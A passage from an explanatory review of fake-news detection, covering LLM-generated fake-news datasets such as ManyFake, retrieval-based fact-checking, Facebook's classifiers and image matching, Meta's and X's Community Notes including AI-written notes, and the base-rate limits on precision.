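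The false alarms matter because ordinary publishers use language models too. Su and colleagues cite a count in which synthetic articles increased by 79% on mainstream sites and by 342% on misinformation sites between January 2022 and April 2023. The large RoBERTa model wrongly flagged 19% of human-written real articles. If a language model had rewritten a fifth of all truthful articles, the overall false-alarm rate would be

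$$0.8 \times 0.19 + 0.2 \times 0.76 \approx 0.30.$$

The remedy works for ChatGPT's paraphrases of celebrity and political news from one period. Other language models have different styles, so a team would probably have to collect new examples and retrain the detector when writers switched models.

### Many Ways to Be Fake

Su and colleagues' fakes were mostly false from beginning to end. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested articles that mix truth and falsehood in different proportions. Their dataset, ManyFake, starts from 4,000 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated, half of them true and half false. Language models turned this material into 6,798 fake articles using six strategies:

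- Direct prompting: the model invents a news event on a given topic.
- False statement expansion: it treats a false claim as true and builds a story around it.
- Minor misrepresentation: it changes small details of a true story.
- Fact mismatch: it combines a true claim with misleading context from a related story.
- Contextual fabrication: it invents a background for a true claim.
- Style imitation: it writes a false story in the style of an existing news article.

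Another model then revised each article by adding invented authorities, extra background or further true statements, or by making the style more journalistic. It revised about half of the articles one to three times in succession. For the others, it wrote three versions and kept the one it rated most convincing.

One article expands on the false claim that the Three Stooges performed at the first Super Bowl halftime show in 1967. It gives the correct stadium, names two university marching bands, and attributes the story's historical importance to a "National Archive of Live Entertainment" that the model made up.

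The strategies are ones that participants used to write fake news with a language model in an earlier experiment, reported in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024). Human judges and language models were both only about 60% accurate in judging the resulting articles. Mixing several prompting strategies made the fakes harder for both to detect, and the language models had particular trouble with local news.

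For ManyFake, the researchers gave each detector an article's title and text and required it to answer 1 for fake or 0 for real, without searching the web. The table covers five of the eleven configurations and shows the share of fakes each one caught among the articles with successive revisions. "Low" means no reasoning for GPT-5.1 and minimal reasoning for Gemini-3-Flash, and "medium" is a higher setting for both.

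| Strategy | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1, low | GPT-5.1, medium | Gemini-3-Flash, low | Gemini-3-Flash, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement expansion | 29% | 87% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Direct prompting | 10% | 73% | 67% | 82% | 92% |
| Contextual fabrication | 2% | 60% | 56% | 67% | 78% |
| Style imitation | 12% | 62% | 64% | 67% | 75% |
| Minor misrepresentation | 2% | 49% | 52% | 55% | 66% |
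| Fact mismatch | 2% | 50% | 47% | 58% | 66% |

The newer models caught far more fakes than GPT-4o, which accepted nearly every story that started from a true claim. Even the best configuration missed about a third of the articles with small alterations or mismatched context. It caught slightly fewer of these, 61% and 63% respectively, when the writing model had chosen the most convincing of three versions.

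Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning improves detection, mainly when the central claim is entirely false, but their figures fit this conclusion poorly. Gemini-3-Flash improved on all six strategies. It gained about 11 percentage points on contextual fabrication and on minor misrepresentation, which start from true claims, but only three points on false statement expansion, where it had little room to improve. GPT-5.1 improved on only three of the six strategies, and its average fell from 63% to 62%.

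Adding true statements or improving the style made fakes harder to detect than adding authorities or background did. Invented authorities probably give a detector more to check. A model with broad knowledge may flag a "National Archive of Live Entertainment" as unfamiliar, whereas true statements contain no errors to flag.

The two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, did relatively well on AI and technology and poorly on COVID-19 and public health. GPT-5.1 also had trouble with local news, and Gemini-3-Flash with politics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' training text covers technology better, while local and health stories require more specialised knowledge.

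All of these percentages are recall, the share of fake articles flagged, because ManyFake contains no real articles. A program that flagged everything would score 100%. Gemini-3-Flash's 95% would be much less impressive if the model also flagged a third of real articles. The newer models may be better at detecting falsehoods, or they may flag more articles of every kind, and the experiment cannot show which.

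The labels are also less certain for the mixed stories. An article is labeled fake based on the instructions that produced it, not on a check of its claims. Two researchers reviewed 480 articles before the revision stage and flagged 49. In 17 of these, the model had corrected the falsehood it was supposed to spread, and 18 contained claims that the reviewers could not establish as true or false. Wang and colleagues filtered out the corrected stories and estimate that 96% of the remaining sample met their standard. Some of the apparent misses may still be articles with very little wrong in them, especially under minor misrepresentation.

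### Whether retrieval solves the generalisation problem

A detector without web access cannot tell whether a small detail in a report of a recent event has been changed, since both versions may be equally plausible. Retrieval could fix this, because a model that compares a claim with documents does not need to recognise a publisher's style or have seen the topic before, and new documents can cover new events without retraining. DeVerna and colleagues argue that language models are limited in fact-checking mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it.

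Their best results, though, came when the models were given work that fact-checkers had already done. For a new claim, the system has to find the evidence itself, which can fail for simple technical reasons. In the 2024 competition, one team found that for 297 of 500 development claims, the organisers' software had not correctly extracted the text of at least one necessary document. The 2026 winner downloaded the supplied pages again with better software and obtained 24% more text about the claims' wording.

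Systems can also misuse the evidence they find. The 2024 organisers reviewed 20 answers from each of the top four systems, choosing cases where an automatic check had not confirmed that the cited document supported the answer. The documents supported all 20 of the winner's answers but only 12 of the fourth-placed system's. Some errors came from taking a passage out of context.

Even accurate evidence can lead to the wrong verdict if a system checks each statement separately. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* gives the example of a false story in which the US congressman Adam Schiff described President Trump's call with Ukraine's president before the White House released its record of the call. The White House actually released the record a day before Schiff spoke. A search would confirm that both events happened but could miss the false order. The researchers built ChronoFake, a dataset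 of 30,706 articles, to test for this error. In its false articles, all the events are real and only their order is wrong. Some of its true articles use flashbacks, so a detector cannot succeed by flagging every story told out of order.

Deliberate attempts to deceive the search remain largely untested. The AVeriTeC organisers added distracting pages by searching for altered names, dates and events, but these were ordinary pages about other things. Someone who invented an archive to support a story could also build a website for it, and a search would then find apparent confirmation. A system could favour trusted sources, but somebody would have to choose them, as with publisher-level labels. That choice can be contentious. The sources that GPT-4o cited had high reliability ratings but leaned left, even when DeVerna and colleagues excluded PolitiFact from the count.

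On balance, retrieval shifts the generalisation problem more than it solves it. It works well when reliable documents about the claim exist and the system finds them, but much less well when a story is new, local or only slightly false. Its one clear advantage over a style-based classifier is that when the system cites its evidence, a person can open the page and check whether it supports the verdict.

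## Detectors in use on platforms and in fact-checking organisations

Platforms and fact-checkers have used detection software since 2016, but they have mostly left the verdict to people. The software does four different jobs:

- Finding claims worth checking: a program picks out factual statements from speeches, broadcasts or posts.
- Ranking items for review: a classifier scores posts by how likely they are to be false, and people check the ones at the top.
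- Matching known falsehoods: once a person has judged an item, a program looks for copies of it.
- Deciding truth alone: a program reaches a verdict and the platform acts on it without a human check.

The most detailed evidence from live use comes from X, formerly Twitter, and concerns ranking. Facebook has published large counts of matched copies but no error rates. The main published score for finding claims comes from a test on labelled sentences. The companies' accounts contain no field evidence that software alone can decide what is true.

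### Facebook's programme from 2016

Facebook started paying attention to outside fact-checkers' verdicts in December 2016, a month after the US election. By mid-2018 it had 25 partner organisations in 14 countries. Lyons (2018), in *Hard Questions*, a company account of the programme, describes these steps:

1. Software looks for suspicious stories, using reports from users and comments that express disbelief. In the United States, a classifier trained on articles that fact-checkers had already reviewed also helps.
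2. Fact-checkers rate the story and write an article explaining the rating.
3. If the rating is "false", Facebook shows the story lower in people's feeds, which cuts its future views by more than 80% on average.
4. Pages and websites that repeatedly share false stories lose reach for everything they post, and can no longer earn advertising money on Facebook.

The fact-checkers did not have to check the stories the software flagged, and they could also find stories themselves. PolitiFact, one of the US partners, says that fact-checkers chose claims by their own editorial standards. A mistake by the classifier therefore mostly wasted a fact-checker's time, and a true story lost reach only if a person misjudged it.

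In at least one case, Facebook came close to letting software decide alone. *Increasing Our Efforts to Fight False News* (Lyons, 2018) announced that the company was starting to use machine learning to identify and demote foreign pages "likely to spread financially-motivated hoaxes", though the software judged pages rather than stories. Facebook gave no figures for how often it was right.

### One verdict, thousands of copies

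Matching lets a few fact-checkers affect many posts. After a French fact-checker debunked the claim that pricking a stroke patient's finger with a needle could save their life, Facebook found more than 1,400 links on over 20 domains that spread the claim.

Images need a different method because a screenshot or a cropped copy has different pixels from the original. Facebook's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) describes SimSearchNet, a neural network that turns each image into a compact list of numbers and compares it with a database of images that fact-checkers have judged. It ran on every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, billions a day. In April 2020 Facebook put warnings on about 50 million COVID-19 items, based on around 7,500 fact-checks.

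Mistakes multiply in the same way. Facebook gives the example of an image that is almost identical to a false one but has harmless text on its banner. If 1% of April's labels were wrong, half a million legitimate posts carried a warning. Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) describes an improved version of the network as having "extremely high precision" but gives no number.

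Paraphrases are even harder to match, because "Masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe" make the same claim in different words, and changing a single word can make a false post true. Facebook built separate systems to find such variations and said it could send them to fact-checkers for review. Using human review here seems sensible, because a program can identify copies of an image much more reliably than sentences that mean the same thing.

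Outside observers found that Facebook missed many copies of debunked content. The Columbia Journalism Review concluded from its own analysis that Facebook still struggled to recognise similar content at scale. The campaign group Avaaz identified 119 pages that had each shared debunked content at least three times, with an estimated 5.2 billion views in a year, and said that many seemed to escape the penalties for repeat offenders. Recall cannot be calculated from either analysis, because nobody outside the company knows how many copies there were in total.

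### What the ranking software sent to fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) gives a partial view of what Facebook's ranking software picked. Facebook supplied 796 links for the study, using an automated process that favoured articles that were about civic or health topics, that its models rated as likely to be false, or that many people had shared.

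Of these links, 299 had no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, and 34 no longer worked. The researchers drew 207 articles at random from the rest and had three professional fact-checkers investigate each one. All three gave the same rating ("true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure") to only 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%.

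These figures show how uncertain the labels are. In the 42.0% of cases with one dissenter, a checker picked at random would be that dissenter a third of the time. So for about 14% of the articles, a single checker would give a rating that both colleagues rejected. Facebook's US classifier learned from ratings of this kind. The figures don't give the classifier's precision, because an article could be in the sample just for being popular. The researchers also could not audit how Facebook had chosen the links.

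The study's main result was a cheaper way to label articles. Groups of 26 ordinary Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, rated each article from its headline, first sentence and publisher, without doing any research. Their average rating separated articles that most fact-checkers called true from the others with an AUC of 0.86. A group of ten cost about $0.90 per article. At the best cut-off, the crowds were right about 74% of the time on articles that divided the fact-checkers and 83% on those that did not. This accuracy is good enough for choosing what to check first, but not for removing posts.

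### Full Fact and claims worth checking

Fact-checking organisations usually start with too much text to check. Full Fact, a British charity, has built tools that scan news and transcripts, pick out sentences containing checkable claims, and compare them with claims it has already checked. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), which Full Fact staff worked on with academics including Zubiaga, tested a classifier on sentences from British political television. It separated claims from other sentences with an F1 of 0.83. This laboratory test did not measure how much time the tools save or how many important claims they miss.

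It is also much easier to tell whether a sentence contains a claim than whether the claim is worth checking. In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity Full Fact assessed 112 false or altered items made with AI. It judged 94 substantially misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. Only 46 of the 112 had a real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest or financial loss. A perfect detector of inaccuracy would flag all 112, and a person would still have to identify those 46.

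### Meta after January 2025

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and replace them with Community Notes, a system it copied from X. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and a note appears only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

This also affected Meta's software. The matching system copies existing verdicts, and the ranking classifier was trained on fact-checkers' ratings. Without US partners, Meta no longer gets new American verdicts from the programme for either purpose. A classifier trained on the old verdicts would probably become less accurate as topics change, as other detectors have.

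The company's figures for the new system measure volume. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites Meta's report of 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes after a year and a half, or about one note for every 28 contributors. Meta also said that over 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026. The number of notes can't be fairly compared with the number of items Facebook put warnings on in April 2020, which was a thousand times larger, because those items were copies and each note may appear on more than one post.

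Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day as under the old US programme, and that Community Notes needs time to become established. Both sides could be right, because volunteers may be annotating different posts from those AFP checked.

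The November 2026 midterms were the first national US vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that volunteers annotated politicians' posts, which the old programme of professional fact-checkers had largely exempted, but that not all of their notes were fact-checks.

Professional fact-checking continues elsewhere, but may not for long. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Meta's oversight board called notes an insufficient replacement for fact-checking and asked the company to keep both (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

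### AI-written notes on X

X has gone further with automation and published much more about it. Since September 2025, outside developers and the company have been able to run AI programs that propose notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these programs, the Community Writer, and how it performed over four weeks in June 2026. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs both the program and the notes system.

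The program works as follows:

1. Users request a note on a post, or ask X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. X sorts posts into four feeds according to how many such signals they have.
2. A small neural network, the Notable Post Model, predicts which posts will end up with a note that people rate helpful. It uses the post's content, its author's history, and how often people view and share it.
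3. Two versions of Grok search for evidence and draft notes. They can also decline to write one.
4. Other models reject drafts that people are unlikely to find helpful.
5. Volunteers rate the notes that remain, and their ratings decide which ones appear. The program deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

The largest feed shows how much each step filters out:

| Stage, largest feed | Posts |
|---|---|
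| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 |
| Draft note written | 76,787 |
| Note submitted for rating | 8,981 |
| Note shown to the public | 946 |

The Notable Post Model discarded 83% of the live posts in this feed. Before that step, the feed included 73.4% of all the posts on X that got a helpful note from a human writer. Afterwards it included 55.8%, so the model kept about three quarters of the helpfully noted posts in the feed.

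Before any classifier ran, users' requests had already picked out posts that were more likely to get helpful human notes. The smallest feed, which requires the most requests, had about 428 posts a day, compared with 24,389 in the largest. It had a third as many posts that got helpful notes as the largest feed did, so such posts were about 19 times as common there. Waiting for more requests adds delay, and half of the posts in the smallest feed were more than ten hours old, compared with about three hours in the largest.

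The Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed during those weeks, but only about one in ten of the posts it submitted notes for had one shown. Many notes never receive enough ratings to be shown, so the other posts were not necessarily true.

### What "helpful" measures

X's ratings are a new kind of label. To calculate them, a program fits a model that predicts how user $u$ will rate note $n$:

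$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates notes, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale that in practice runs from left to right. If only right-leaning users like a note, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for their ratings. If users on both sides like it, $i_n$ has to rise instead. A note appears when $i_n$ is high enough.

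The label therefore records agreement between people who usually disagree. This is a stricter test than the believability ratings in Castillo and colleagues' 2011 study, but agreement is still not the same as truth. The two can coincide, and Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But an accurate note on a divisive claim may never win agreement. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis that the most polarising claims on Meta's platforms could go without notes for this reason.

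Li and Bakker (2026) provide a more independent test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Individual raters preferred the AI's notes. The advantage was about ten percentage points among raters near the political centre and shrank towards both extremes, faster on the right.

X nevertheless showed only 13.07% of the AI's notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of this gap, because AI writers could not see a post until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the scoring program pulls a note's score, $i_n$, towards zero when it has few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's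 notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18.

The AI did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. This fits the results from the AVeriTeC competitions and RealTimeNews-25, where systems depended heavily on finding good evidence. But raters judged helpfulness, so the experiment does not establish that the AI's notes were more accurate.

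### How common fake news is, and what precision to expect

The low base rate of fake news limits what any of these systems could do without people. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records and estimated what their owners could have seen. Of all the political links in these feeds, 5.0% led to fake news sites. The average person's share was lower, at 1.18%, because 1% of the accounts received 80% of the exposures.

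*Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) covered Americans' media use on television, phones and computers. Fake news made up an estimated 0.15% of the time they spent on media, according to New Scientist's *There probably isn’t as much fake news in the media*. News of any kind made up only 14% of consumption, according to slides by Watts (2021), one of the researchers, so fake news was about 1% of news.

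The table applies these shares to the detector from the beginning, which is right on 95% of fake items and 95% of real ones.

| What the share covers | Share fake | Precision | False-alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All political links shown to the Twitter panel | 5.0% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Political links shown to the average member | 1.18% | 18% | 1.1% |
| All news, including television | 1% | 16% | 1.0% |
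| Links to sites with almost only invented stories | 0.7% | 12% | 0.7% |
| All media time | 0.15% | 3% | 0.14% |

These shares are rough guides because Grinberg and colleagues labelled publishers rather than individual stories, and because all the figures measure exposures or time, whereas a classifier judges each post once. If false stories get more views than true ones, they make up a smaller share of posts than of exposures.

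The same concentration suggests that platforms could reduce exposure to fake news without judging individual stories. Seven websites accounted for more than half of the exposures to fake news in the Twitter panel. In a simulation, limiting each account to 20 political links a day removed 32% of the content from fake news sites and affected only 1% of what people outside the most active group posted.

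### Who bears the false alarms

At a precision of 18%, most flagged items would be real. If a platform demoted all flagged items the way Facebook demoted false stories, each would lose about 80% of its future views.

Publishers are affected first, and their losses can go beyond a single story, because repeated strikes reduce a whole page's reach and cut off its income. Facebook let publishers dispute a rating or correct an article, and removed the strike if the fact-checker agreed. But news loses its value quickly, so a successful appeal may come too late to bring readers back. Satirists face a particular problem because some fake news sites also call themselves satire.

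The errors probably affect some outlets more than others, as Bozarth and Budak's results for right-leaning and small sites suggest. In a 2021 study, Allen and colleagues make a similar point about the public's ratings of publishers, which penalise accurate new and specialised outlets because people distrust outlets they don't know. These outlets are also the most likely to have a local story before anyone else can confirm it.

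Missing a false story also does harm, because readers may take the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody has checked the post. A platform that raises its threshold to avoid flagging true stories would leave more false ones that appear to have been checked.

### How readers respond to labels

Facebook reported that people who saw a warning label did not go on to view the content 95% of the time. It gave no comparison figure for unlabelled posts, which people also often scroll past, so this is weak evidence of the label's effect. Studies of X are more informative. Miller and colleagues cite one in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that found a 62% reduction in the spread of misleading posts. *Trust the crowd* reports that crowdsourced fact-checks lower people's confidence in false claims as much as expert ones do.

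Verdicts from a language model can work less well, even when most of them are right, as DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed in an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). More than 2,000 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, some saw human fact-checks, and others saw only the headlines.

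ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, but it gave uncertain answers for most of the true ones and labelled some of them false. Overall, its assessments did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its answer was uncertain, perhaps because they had expected it to label false headlines as false. Newer models mislabel fewer headlines, but any system that gives uncertain answers could still increase belief in false ones.

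People do not seem to distrust AI verdicts in general. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 291 people saw six headlines in simulated social media posts labelled by either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Each participant saw either contradicting evidence, a warning about suspicious wording, or no explanation for the label.

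Average trust in the two kinds of checker was about the same. The researchers think this is because participants saw AI as objective but lacking in human judgment, and the two beliefs cancelled out. With only about 97 people per type of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. It measured trust, which is useful only if the checkers' verdicts are right.

Participants trusted AI more for spotting suspicious wording, and humans more for combining evidence from several sources. The first belief looks mistaken, because wording misled the models in the ISOT results. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks AI can sift evidence from many sources more efficiently than people can, "despite what people think".

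### What outside researchers cannot see

X publishes its notes, the ratings and the program that scores them, and the Community Writer's code and prompts are also public. Li and Bakker could run their own experiment because this material was available. Facebook published neither the precision nor the recall of its classifiers, and Allen and colleagues had to accept the articles it chose to give them. Twitter bought Fabula AI, but there is no public record of how well the start-up's method worked on live posts.

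Most outside checks of platforms also cannot measure how many false posts went unnoticed. Avaaz, the Columbia Journalism Review and Mantzarlis all started from falsehoods that fact-checkers had already found, and the tests on X cover only posts that users had already flagged.

To estimate those, researchers would have to check a random sample of everything people see. If 1% of items were fake, they would need to check about 10,000 to find 100 fakes. Allen and colleagues allowed their fact-checkers up to half an hour per item in a trial round. At that rate, the work could take one person 5,000 hours. A large platform could afford this, but independent researchers would also need the platform to give them the sample.
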